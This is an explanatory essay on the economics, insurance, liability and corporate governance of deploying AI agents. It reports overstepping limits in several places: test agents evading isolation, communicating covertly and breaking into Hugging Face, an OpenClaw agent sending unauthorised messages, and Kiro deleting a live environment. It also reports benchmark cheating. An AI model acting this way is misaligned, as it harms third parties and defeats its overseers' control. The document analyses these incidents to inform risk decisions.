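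In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a Project Syndicate commentary for general readers, Gans proposes small-scale experiments to find harms while people can still limit the damage, instead of a pause in development. This fits his formal model only if a small experiment reveals more than its size would suggest. In a reprint of the commentary, Gans (2024) also recommends making adoption easier to reverse, which doesn't depend on that assumption. For a company with agents, that means measures such as tested backups and delayed deletions, which make it safer to learn by using the agent.

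### What a company can learn from others

Both kinds of learning apply to office agents. Outside testers can measure how often a model obeys planted instructions, and the invoice company benefits from their results without deploying anything. It can also learn from other companies' accidents, such as PocketOS's loss, which showed why a company should check where its host stores backups.

Waiting is a good response to doubts about the model, but it will not teach the company what its own access keys allow or whether its backups work, because no outsider can tell it these things. The company can find out by inspecting its systems, or by running a trial in which someone tries to misuse a key and restore a deleted file.

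A company can learn from others only if one of them adopts first. Suppose ten companies face the choice in the first table. If at least one adopts now, those that wait learn from the result and expect 9, while an early adopter expects 5. If all ten wait, they learn nothing and get 0. Each would therefore like another to go first. If each decides alone, and waits with the probability that makes waiting and adopting equally attractive, there is a 41% chance that nobody adopts. With only two companies, the chance is 20%.

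Trials reduce this problem. A company that runs the one-tenth trial expects 8.5, only 0.5 less than those that watch, and the chance that all ten hold back falls to about 4%. This assumes that the trial works and that the company tells the others what it found. Companies may prefer to keep an embarrassing failure quiet, so those that wait may never get the information they are waiting for.

Gordon, Loeb and colleagues suggest a way around this for security spending. In their extended example, the company joins a group whose members must report their breaches and how they responded, and which excludes companies that only listen. The reports let the company predict the consultant's savings with 85% accuracy. It hires at once if the reports are encouraging and otherwise waits, which raises the value of its plan from $600,000 to $646,000. Companies that use agents could share trial results in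 the same way, which would shorten the wait for everyone, provided members report honestly.

### The case for adopting early

In the four-plan example, a company that waits loses only the first period's gain. People who favour early adoption think it loses more.

One argument for adopting now is that rivals who adopt first gain a lead. If a company that waits also loses c in customers who never come back, waiting is worth 9 − c, and adopting now is better once c exceeds 4, or 40% of what the agent brings in per period. A permanent loss that large is possible in a market where customers rarely switch suppliers. But a rival with agents may produce more without attracting any customers. Demirer and colleagues found that new applications multiplied but their total use did not. A latecomer can also usually buy the same model as the leader, often in a better version. And the company can learn for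 free from a rival's early start, which is the reason for letting others go first. The argument for adopting now is strongest where the leader gains something that a latecomer can't buy, and a manager who relies on it should be able to say what that is.

Skills are one possible reason to adopt now, because they take time to build. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers doubled their output only after about nine months of using AI. If practice in the first period raised the second period's gain by more than 4, adopting now would beat waiting. The need for practice is a good reason to start using agents early, but a weak reason to give them access to the payment system early, because staff seldom need to give an agent dangerous permissions to learn how to use it. Clerks can learn to brief an agent, check its work and spot its usual mistakes while it drafts entries that they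 release themselves. A few people can learn in a trial and teach the rest. Some of the skill will also go out of date as the tools change.

The argument that staff will use agents anyway is harder to dismiss. Armstrong, in *Openclaw just showed how fast your workforce can outrun your controls*, advises managers to assume that employees are already using OpenClaw, and warns that blanket bans lead them to hide their experiments. His article is an opinion piece and gives no figures for how many employees do this. But if he is right, a company that forbids agents does not avoid their risks by waiting. Suppose secret use amounts to one-tenth of full deployment. The company then bears the same average loss of 1.5 as in an official trial, for the same gain of 1, but it doesn't learn what went wrong because nobody reports it. Armstrong adds that there may be no logs to examine afterwards, and that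 dismissing an employee does not recover copied data.

A restricted official agent may remove much of the temptation to use agents secretly, because employees break a rule more readily when they have no permitted way to do the job. The risk of secret use therefore doesn't show that the company should deploy agents widely. Armstrong himself thinks most organisations should not deploy OpenClaw broadly, and recommends sandboxes and tightly limited pilots, with extreme caution around customer data and financial controls. The company also has to enforce its limits, because an employee who finds the official agent too weak may install another. If secret use would stay the same whatever the company does, it is no reason to prefer one plan over another.

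Advocates of early adoption also point out that attackers already have capable AI. This is true, and it strongly supports some uses of agents. As in the consultant example, a company that postpones searching its own software for flaws remains exposed to attackers, and a single break-in could cost more than a year of searching. But the same fact weakens the case for an invoice agent, which does nothing to protect the company and becomes more dangerous as attackers improve. If stronger attackers raised the chance of a costly flaw from 10% to 15%, adopting now would go from a gain of 5 to a loss of 2.5, while waiting for others to reveal the flaw would still be worth 8.5. The company could therefore run an agent on its own code in a sandbox this month and still delay giving the invoice agent bank access.

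## Catastrophic losses and who bears them

The four-plan example assumed that a loss of $150,000 would not ruin the company. A catastrophic loss threatens an organisation's survival or hits many organisations at once. The invoice company would suffer the first kind if a thief used its agent to empty the company's bank account the week before payday. The second could happen if thousands of companies ran the same agent and one hostile text worked on all of them, even if no single company lost enough to close.

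### Why averages mislead

In *Tough new laws to strengthen the UK's defences against cyber attacks*, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology put the average cost of a significant cyber attack at just over £190,000. Miller writes in the opinion piece *Cyber security* that a single attack cost the retailer Marks & Spencer around £300 million in profit, about 1,600 times that average. The department also cites an official estimate that an attack on critical infrastructure could raise government borrowing by more than £30 billion, twice what all cyber attacks cost the UK in a year.

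When a few events make up most of the total losses, a sample will often contain none of them. Suppose 999 incidents in 1,000 cost $100,000 each and the last costs $1 billion. The true average is about $1.1 million. A firm that studies 100 incidents has a 90% chance of seeing only small ones, and would then estimate the average at $100,000, one-eleventh of the true average. Any estimate of severity based on past breach costs, including the one in Choi's calibration, can be too low for this reason.

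Even a correct average can be a poor guide for a firm that might fail. Suppose 1,000 firms each start with $1 million. Without agents, each grows by 2% a year. With agents, each grows by 5% a year but has a 2% chance every year of a loss that wipes it out.

| After 20 years | Firms still in business | Value of each survivor | Average over all 1,000 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without agents | 1,000 | $1.49 million | $1.49 million |
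| With agents | About 668 | $2.65 million | $1.77 million |

An investor who owns a small share of every firm does better when the firms deploy the agents. But someone who owns only one of the firms has a one-in-three chance of losing it, and a failed firm can't make up its loss in later years.

Such an owner could first decide how large a loss the firm could survive, then refuse any permission that could cause a larger one, and only then compare average gains and losses. If the invoice company could survive losing $500,000, its agent should not be able to pay from an account that holds $800,000. A $500 limit on each payment wouldn't prevent a larger loss, because the agent could make more than 1,000 bad payments. Having the agent pay from a separate account that never holds more than $50,000 would cap what it can pay out.

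Every firm accepts some small chance of ruin. A rule against any such risk would forbid even renting a warehouse, because the building might burn down. Long records of fires show how small that chance is for warehouses, but no comparable record exists for agents. The ceiling on the account is useful partly because it limits the loss however likely that loss is.

### When many firms lose at once

Firms usually buy insurance against losses that could ruin them. An insurer can cover such losses because only a few of its customers suffer them in the same year.

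Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million. It should expect about ten claims a year, or $100 million. If the firms' losses are independent, the total will rarely be far from that. But if the whole 1% comes from a flaw in an agent they all use, either no firm has a loss or all of them do.

| Source of each firm's 1% risk | Average claims per year | Most years | Bad year |
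|---|---|---|---|
| Separate causes | $100 million | $70 million to $130 million | $180 million or more, about one year in 100 |
| Half separate, half a shared flaw | About $100 million | $30 million to $70 million | $10 billion, one year in 200 |
| A shared flaw only | $100 million | Nothing | $10 billion, one year in 100 |

An insurer must also be able to pay claims in a bad year. If investors want 5% a year for keeping money available, a $200 million reserve for losses with separate causes costs $10 million a year, or $10,000 per firm. A $10 billion reserve for losses from the shared flaw costs $500,000 per firm. With claims averaging $100,000 per firm each year, the annual premium would be about $110,000 for separate causes and about $600,000 for the shared flaw. Few firms would pay $600,000 to cover a 1% chance of losing $10 million.

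Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. Firms that use the same model give it different permissions and keep different backups, so the same flaw would ruin some and barely affect others. A developer that learns of a flaw in time can also withdraw the model from everyone at once. On the other hand, using several developers' models does not make failures independent if the firms share another supplier. Irregular, the company whose test machines let Anthropic's and Google's models reach the internet, also tested a model for Meta. Meta blames a misconfiguration by Irregular for that model's break-in at another company, according to The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*

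### What insurers will cover

Kevin Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, has said that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company. Insurers worry instead about a fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. This concern has affected some kinds of policy much more than others.

General liability insurance pays when a company injures someone, damages their property or defames them. In January 2026, ISO, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American market, published exclusions for generative AI that insurers can choose to add. The broadest removes coverage for all three kinds of claim, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. The insurers AIG, WR Berkley and Great American had asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI. Berkley's proposed exclusion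 applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, while AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion.

*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November, AI exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and through errors and omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says that insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it, and that most companies have not bought AI-specific cover. Her company aims to sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI risk, so it may benefit from this concern.

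Cyber insurance, which pays for break-ins and the cost of recovering from them, has instead moved towards covering AI-related losses. Leading cyber insurers now offer wording that expressly covers security failures caused by AI, according to an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). In December, the law firm Stewarts wrote in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) that insurers had not widely adopted exclusions that would leave a victim of an autonomous attack without cover. But a $5 million policy may pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. Some policies also exclude events in which one AI failure hits many customers, the kind of event behind the $10 billion year in the table.

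As Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* explains, most cyber policies are also written around a specific security event, such as unauthorised access, but an agent can cause a loss with access its owner deliberately gave it. The invoice company could probably claim if a thief broke into its mailbox, but might not be able to if the agent misread a reminder and paid a supplier twice. Accidental deletions like the one at PocketOS may therefore be harder to insure than attacks.

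A few insurers sell policies designed for AI. Reuters reports that Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL cover risks such as models performing worse than promised, false output, and copyright or patent infringement. These policies may suit a company that sells a chatbot, but a company whose agent can change live systems would need to check that its policy also covers the agent's actions.

AI Central argues that insurers could regulate AI faster than any government, because they can charge careless customers more. To do this, they must be able to tell careful customers from careless ones, and Reuters reports that they have little claims history to judge by. If an insurer excludes AI losses from a policy, the firm gets no discount for better controls, but it bears more of its losses itself and so has more reason to prevent them.

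### Who gains and who pays

The people who benefit from an agent's access are often not the ones who would bear the losses from its misuse. An employee saves time by giving an agent broad permissions, but the employer bears the risk. Similarly, the vendor collects subscription fees from a customer that has to deal with any breach. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that one major provider's new commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A loss is an external cost when it falls on someone other than the party that chose to deploy the agent. For example, a data leak can harm a business's customers and suppliers, who may never have known that it used an agent.

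Employers and customers can refuse the arrangement or ask for better terms, but outsiders can't. Choi's formula counts outsiders' losses only if the firm has to pay for them.

Suppose the invoice agent saves the company $50,000 a year but has a 1% chance each year of leaking every supplier's prices. A leak would cost the company $1 million and its suppliers $6 million. A control that costs $10,000 a year would cut the chance of a leak to 0.1%. The table shows the company's expected annual gain under three rules.

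| What the company has to pay for | Agent without the control | Agent with the control | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own loss | $40,000 | $39,000 | No control |
| All the harm, but it owns only $2 million | $30,000 | $38,000 | Control |
| All the harm, however large | −$20,000 | $33,000 | Control |

The last row also shows the combined result for the company and its suppliers. Under the first rule, the company rejects a control that would prevent $63,000 a year in expected losses, because it would bear only $9,000 of those losses itself. Making it liable for the rest changes its decision, even though it could not pay for the whole leak.

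Without such a control, liability would not be enough. A company with $2 million would still expect to gain $30,000 from deploying the agent, although everyone together would expect to lose $20,000. Its owners can lose no more than the company has, and its suppliers would bear the remaining $5 million, so a ruinous loss can look less serious to the owners than it is.

### The attack on Hugging Face

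The main case so far of AI agents harming a third party happened during internal testing rather than a customer's deployment. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for AI developers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the incident began. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit flaws in software. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products. OpenAI had tried to keep them apart from each other and off the internet, but the agents found ways to leave each other messages in a shared internal system and to get online. Some agents stuck on the hardest tasks then looked for help elsewhere.

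Over the weekend of 11 July, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and obtained a limited amount of private data. About 700 agents took part, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. An internal research model was responsible for most of the break-in, but agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, also copied some private test data into a public dataset. One agent described the attack in its recorded reasoning as "arguably unauthorized".

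The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating but believed the test would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

Hugging Face had no part in the test but had to repair the damage. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials, hired outside investigators and reported the attack to the police. It also had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It finished the work with an open model on its own computers.

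Hugging Face also advised its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. If, for illustration, 100,000 users each spent ten minutes on this, they would lose almost 17,000 hours in total. Nobody would sue over ten minutes, so when a loss is spread this thinly, users will probably bear it themselves.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, also chose not to sue. He has said that his company lacks the time and resources for a legal fight, according to Playtech's Romanian-language article *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. He asked OpenAI to publish full records of what the agents did and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for work on security tools. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when Jacobs (2026) wrote *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*.

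OpenAI bore some of the losses itself, since it had to investigate, rebuild some of its systems and delay training. But it had chances to prevent the attack. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed after repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). For the weeks before that, outsiders depend mainly on OpenAI's own account.

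Like the break-ins described earlier, the attack is weak evidence of how often an office agent would do the same, but it does show who bears the loss. The Medicare breach followed the same pattern, since OpenAI ran the model and an Australian agency had to take its portal offline. Dickinson Wright mentions a third possible case, a May attack involving hundreds of packages that forced RubyGems, a public library of software for programmers, to temporarily stop accepting new accounts. Independent researchers attribute the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI says it is investigating.

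### What courts have decided

Courts have rejected the idea that a company can blame its software. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a discount after his flight, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay, according to The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* A California law also stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own, according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*.

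Even with that excuse ruled out, it is unclear who is liable. An American law against unauthorised access to computers requires intent, and The Indian Express reported in August that no court had decided whose intent counts when a program breaks in by itself. In the closest ruling, on 5 August, an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under that law against Perplexity. Perplexity's AI agents had entered private customer accounts, but they were acting for human users rather than on their own.

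A victim who can't prove intent can claim that the company was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable harm. Each published break-in makes the next one easier to foresee. The warning signs that OpenAI missed could also help show that a harm was foreseeable.

A claim for damages is harder to make when many parties are involved with an agent. The Business Times describes an example from a discussion paper that a Singapore government working group published in May. An AI personal assistant hacks a server to complete a class booking for its user and leaks other people's data. The company that built the model has never heard of the server's owner, so it is unclear whether it owed the owner a duty of care. An employee may also have installed the agent without the employer's knowledge.

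On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed the first lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. The suit accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" and asks a California court to bar the company from accessing other people's computers without permission. The group's founder told Axios that he wants legal mechanisms that connect such harm to a responsible person or company. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The group says the incident harmed it by diverting its staff from other work, though the agents did not attack it. A court could find that harm too indirect and dismiss the case without deciding who is liable for an agent's actions.

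Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. By October, developers had faced no punishment for failing to contain their agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026).

### What lawmakers propose

On 1 October, the American senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Dickinson Wright says that, if it passes, both the companies that build agents and the businesses that run them could face civil and criminal liability when an agent hacks something. The vendor's contract already makes the invoice company solely responsible for its agent, and the act could make the company legally liable for the agent's hacking as well.

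The UK is extending a cyber security law through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers services such as healthcare, transport, energy and water, and larger companies that manage other organisations' computers. Members of the House of Lords proposed amendments on AI after the Hugging Face attack, according to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*. In November, the government outlined rules that could require covered organisations to monitor their agents, notify others affected by an incident and preserve the evidence. These rules would still need consultation and Parliament's approval, according to LBC's *Sensitive data exposed through workplace AI*.

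A duty to notify would help outsiders most, because they can't replace a leaked password until they're told it has leaked. Preserving evidence would let them show what happened. But many firms would struggle to comply. LBC reports a survey of 400 security managers in which 56% said agents fell outside their organisation's existing controls, and only 48% could produce records of the types of data that had left through AI tools. BlackFog, which sells software to stop data leaks, paid for the survey.

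Critics think the British plans are too narrow. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, said in October that incident reporting might apply only to the "victims", the operators of essential services, and not to AI companies, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Miller objects to a clause that lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control", because he says a company can't lose oversight it never had. He adds that firms would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. His own company, HelmGuard, found that one of its agents had tried to fetch secrets from its live systems, but the company's defences stopped it.

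None of these proposals ensures that the responsible company can afford to pay for the damage. Keith (2026) reports in *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* that experts at a panel in Washington in October discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act. That law requires operators of American nuclear reactors to carry insurance and to contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than the insurance covers. It also limits their total liability. A similar fund for AI could compensate victims when a small developer could not. It would work less well if a flaw affected every contributor in the same year, and a limit on liability would again leave outsiders to bear the largest losses.

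### Whether an agent has ruined a firm

Defenders of fast adoption point out that no firm is known to have failed because of an agent, and this still appears to be true in early December 2026. PocketOS recovered its data and Hugging Face stayed in business. In August, Reuters wrote that the break-ins disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had caused no reported damage, although Hugging Face certainly had clean-up costs.

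Conventional attacks also suggest that large companies are hard to ruin. Marks & Spencer survived its £300 million loss. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover survived an attack that shut its factories for more than a month, although the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to support the company and its suppliers. A small company could not count on such help, and if it closed after an agent emptied its account, the press might never report it.

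When firms fail independently of one another, their record gives some evidence of the risk. If 10,000 firms had each used an agent with broad access for a year, and none had failed because of it, the 3/n rule would put each firm's yearly chance of ruin below about 3 in 10,000. That would reassure most owners, provided that someone would have noticed a failure and that the firms resembled their own.

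The same record provides almost no evidence about a shared flaw. If 10,000 firms use the same model, a year without a common disaster is closer to one observation than to 10,000. Two such years would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a yearly chance of disaster as high as 78%. Nobody has reason to think the chance is near that high, but the lack of a disaster so far can't show that it is low. Better evidence would come from testing how many firms' agents fall for the same attack and finding out how many of those firms could stop their agents and restore their data on the same day.

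## How organisations have decided

Organisations that had to decide about agents in 2025 and 2026 mostly lacked such tests. They relied on news reports, outside advice and their own estimates of what they could lose. Some banned a tool, others tried it on a separate machine, and some used it widely and tightened the rules after an accident. Two developers also paused some of the work on their own models.

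The reported cases are unrepresentative, because companies rarely publish their internal rules and reporters write mostly about well-known firms. A firm that cites security may also have commercial reasons.

### How OpenClaw spread

OpenClaw is a free personal agent that runs on the user's own computer. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 under another name, and it became popular in late January after a post on the news site Hacker News. *Agents Unleashed* reports that it drew two million visitors and millions of installations within days. It received 250,000 stars on GitHub in 60 days, according to Sergey (2026) in *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works*, a post for the AI security vendor Adversa. A star is more like a bookmark than a download, so it measures interest better than regular use.

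OpenClaw can manage a user's mail and calendar, run programs, browse the web and send messages through apps such as WhatsApp. Krebs on Security (2026) notes that Claude and Microsoft's Copilot can also do these things, but that OpenClaw is designed to take the initiative based on what it knows about the user's life. A user who applies least privilege therefore loses much of what makes OpenClaw attractive.

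Dong-A Ilbo's Korean-language article *AI 맘대로 PC 조작… 네이버 등 ‘오픈클로’ 금지령* (2026) describes two warning signs that had appeared by early February. The security company Wiz had found 1.5 million access keys, 35,000 email addresses and more than 4,000 private messages exposed at Moltbook, a social network for OpenClaw agents. A software engineer had also given OpenClaw access to his text messages, and it sent about 500 messages to his contacts without permission. The leak is mainly evidence about one website's security, but the 500 messages show what the agent itself could do with access its user had granted.

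### Bans at Naver, Kakao, Karrot and Meta

On 8 February 2026, Korean media reported that three of the country's internet companies had told their employees not to use OpenClaw at work: the search company Naver, the messaging company Kakao and the second-hand marketplace Karrot, known in Korea as Danggeun. Kakao said it wanted to protect its information assets and restricted OpenClaw on its internal network and work devices, according to Seo (2026), in *AI Freely Controls Computers*. These were the first bans on a particular AI tool in Korea since early 2025, when companies and public bodies restricted the Chinese model DeepSeek.

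The companies had not reported any losses from OpenClaw. Bizhankook's *'AI-Focused' Naver and Kakao* attributes the bans to a judgement that existing security systems could not control an agent with access to internal systems and data. It also cites the network company Cisco, which warned that such an agent can create leaks ordinary security software has trouble detecting. That software may look for unauthorised logins or known malicious programs, but an agent sends data out through an account its user deliberately connected.

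Meta and other technology companies barred OpenClaw from company devices because they feared unpredictable behaviour and exposed data, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta bans OpenClaw over security fears*, which retells the *Wired* report that made Meta's ban public. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident database, also mentions flaws that let outsiders get past OpenClaw's login or plant malicious text in its logs.

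These companies probably lost little by banning OpenClaw at the time. It was less than three months old, nobody had measured how much office work it saved, and a company could lift its ban in an afternoon. By waiting, companies could also learn from hobbyists, who would discover many of the faults first and suffer the consequences. Shea-Blymyer, the Georgetown researcher, told Goldman that people would learn a lot about OpenClaw before any business tried it.

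Some people in the Korean industry objected to the bans, arguing that companies should build and test as much as they could, according to The Asia Business Daily. This is a good reason for a trial, but not for letting every employee install the agent on a work laptop. Sergey raised a second objection, sharing Armstrong's worry that employees get around bans, as some did when their employers blocked ChatGPT. Adversa benefits when companies adopt agents and pay to secure them, but his objection has some merit. A ban on company devices could not have protected the Gmail account of Summer Yue, who worked at Meta and lost emails to OpenClaw that same month.

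### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

The research and advisory firm Gartner had recommended a broader ban in December 2025. Its report *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now* told companies to block every browser with a built-in agent, such as ChatGPT Atlas. Gartner's reasons included planted instructions, stolen passwords and expensive purchases made by mistake, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*. Gartner also worried that employees would have the browser complete their compulsory security training for them.

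In a summary quoted in Thurrott's *Gartner*, Gartner acknowledged the benefits companies would give up: these browsers could transform how people use websites and could automate transactions. But its advice treated all uses alike. An employee who asks a browser agent to summarise public news pages, in a browser with no saved passwords, risks much less than one who lets it buy supplies, so a company could have allowed summaries of this kind while blocking purchases.

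Advisers also have a reason to be cautious, because clients are more likely to blame them for a security breach than for missed time savings. Their advice may still be sound, since even OpenAI did not expect prompt injection to be completely solved.

Within months, attacks on Anthropic's browser agent became far less successful with Opus 5. A company that had followed Gartner's advice therefore had good reason to reconsider by the summer, at least for low-risk tasks. The newer models did less to address the concern about mistaken purchases, which can happen without an attacker. Gartner called its block temporary, but a company that adopts one also needs to decide in advance what evidence would justify lifting it.

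### Trials on separate machines

Two smaller companies tried OpenClaw in isolation. Dubrink kept it on a machine with no connection to company systems, and Valere gave its staff 60 days to investigate whether they could make it safe for business use. *Wired* reported both cases, and Attack of the Fanboy retells its report. Neither company appears to have published its results.

Many hobbyists did something similar. *Agents Unleashed* reports that Apple's Mac Mini computers sold out as people looked for separate machines to run their agents around the clock. A separate machine protects the files on the owner's main computer, but not a mailbox that the owner logs in to from the new machine.

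Dubrink's arrangement prevents most of the possible loss, but it also keeps the agent from doing most of the work, such as answering the company's mail, which requires a company mailbox. Staff can learn how to instruct the agent and see whether it installs a malicious add-on, but they won't find out whether it would leak a real contract.

A deadline like Valere's makes a trial more useful because someone has to make a decision when it ends. The company learns more if its staff also attack the agent, rather than only giving it ordinary jobs. If they plant 300 hostile messages and the agent resists them all, such attacks could still succeed up to about 1% of the time, by the 3/n rule.

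### China's limits and subsidies

China's government restricted OpenClaw in some places while local authorities paid firms to use it in others. On 5 February 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology warned that a badly configured OpenClaw could expose its users to attacks and leaks. It advised organisations to check whether their installations were open to the internet and to strengthen their login controls, but it did not ban the agent.

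Use grew quickly anyway. Fortune (2026) reports that China's biggest cloud providers, including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, embraced OpenClaw or a version of it within weeks. By 11 March, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them not to install it on office devices. Some also had to report existing installations so that superiors could check and possibly remove them, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026).

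For everyone else, the ministry's vulnerability database published rules for safer use. According to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, these include running only the latest official version, granting the minimum permissions, limiting the agent's exposure to the internet, keeping its logs on and avoiding add-ons that ask for passwords. The rules list connections to messaging apps as a particular danger, because these could give the agent excessive power to read, change and delete files. But many people use OpenClaw through messaging apps, so this precaution could make the agent much less convenient for them.

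In the same week, local districts competed to attract people who build with OpenClaw. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, drafted ten measures, including free help installing the agent. Developers who contributed important code or built add-ons for industry could receive up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000), according to Yicai Global's *China’s Shenzhen District, Wuxi Hi-Tech Zone Seek to Tap OpenClaw AI Popularity*. One-person companies could get up to 10 million yuan, which Fortune calls grants and Caixin Global (2026) calls seed funding. A high-tech zone in Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan.

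In *China's OpenClaw push*, Cheng (2026) counts six districts that released draft subsidy packages within a week, with up to 20 million yuan for a single recipient. Cheng notes that all the packages came from districts, while the cities of Beijing and Shanghai offered no subsidies specific to OpenClaw.

This combination of limits and subsidies may be partly an accident, because the central government set the limits while districts competing with each other provided the money. The division can still seem sensible, since a leak at a state bank could harm millions of customers, while a founder who works alone has fewer records to lose. But a district that attracts new firms gains jobs and taxes, and much of the harm from an insecure agent would fall on people who live elsewhere. A subsidy then encourages firms to take risks that they already have too little reason to avoid.

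Public bodies also kept using agents in some form. Shenzhen Government Online describes a "Government Lobster", named after OpenClaw's mascot, that runs on the government's external network and relies on existing cloud security. It adds that government departments across the country were asking for similar products. The notices therefore seem to have stopped officials from installing OpenClaw themselves while still allowing a managed version on a chosen network.

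### Amazon and its coding agent

Amazon encouraged its programmers to use AI before it had settled all the rules. It set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked their progress closely, according to the Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026). Some employees told the newspaper they doubted the tools were useful for most of their work, given the risk of errors.

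In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. Four people familiar with the matter told a newspaper that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", The Decoder reports. A service that shows customers their spending was interrupted for 13 hours in one part of mainland China. Amazon called this an extremely limited event.

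Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes. In this case, it was working with an engineer who had broader permissions, according to Gizmodo. Amazon had therefore created a way around the approval requirement it already had before the outage.

Amazon blamed user error and called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The company has a point, because anyone with those permissions could have deleted the system, but most engineers asked to fix a fault in a live service would hesitate to delete the whole environment. If the employees' account is right, the agent caused the outage by choosing to do so, which its excessive permissions allowed. Employees also described an earlier outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer, which suggests that the December case was not unique.

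Afterwards, Amazon added what it called "numerous safeguards", including mandatory peer review and staff training. If a team of ten engineers makes 60 changes a week to live systems and each change takes a colleague ten minutes to check, the team spends ten hours a week on review, or an hour per engineer. That is a modest amount of time if the reviewers read carefully, but review was already the bottleneck at other companies that produced more code with AI.

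A second dispute followed in March 2026 over problems at Amazon's shops and other services. Internal documents seen by CNBC and the *Financial Times* had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Fortune (2026) reports that someone deleted the reference to AI before staff met to discuss the incidents. Amazon said that only one incident had involved AI and that its cause was unrelated to AI. Outsiders can't tell whether the deletion was meant to protect a favoured product or to correct a mistake.

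Docker, which sells tools for isolating software, blames a series of AI-related incidents for an estimated 6.3 million lost orders and says they forced Amazon into a "code safety reset". This conflicts with Amazon's statement, and both companies have an interest in whether AI is blamed. An organisation that wants to know whether agents cause its failures should record, before anything goes wrong, which changes an agent made. It can then compare the failure rates of agent-made and other changes without relying on the memory of people who may share the blame.

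### Banks react to other companies' accidents

In November 2026, after an experimental OpenAI model had broken through security barriers, some large and mid-sized American banks were restricting which systems AI agents could reach and what hours they could work. The banks were also considering ways to force an agent to stop in an emergency. The Korean-language article *오픈AI 모델 보안 사고 파장…미국 은행, AI 근무 시간까지 제한* (Kim, 2026) relays this account from a Reuters report.

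Limiting an agent's hours is a crude control, but it makes sense if the bank relies on people to notice trouble, because an agent that misbehaves on a Saturday night may go unnoticed until Monday. A bank that allowed its agents to run only from nine to five on weekdays would leave them idle for 128 of the week's 168 hours. That hardly matters for drafting letters to customers, but it rules out using an agent to repair a website at three in the morning.

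### Pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The paused work was part of the reinforcement learning that prepared models for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer's system rewards success. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, says the company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

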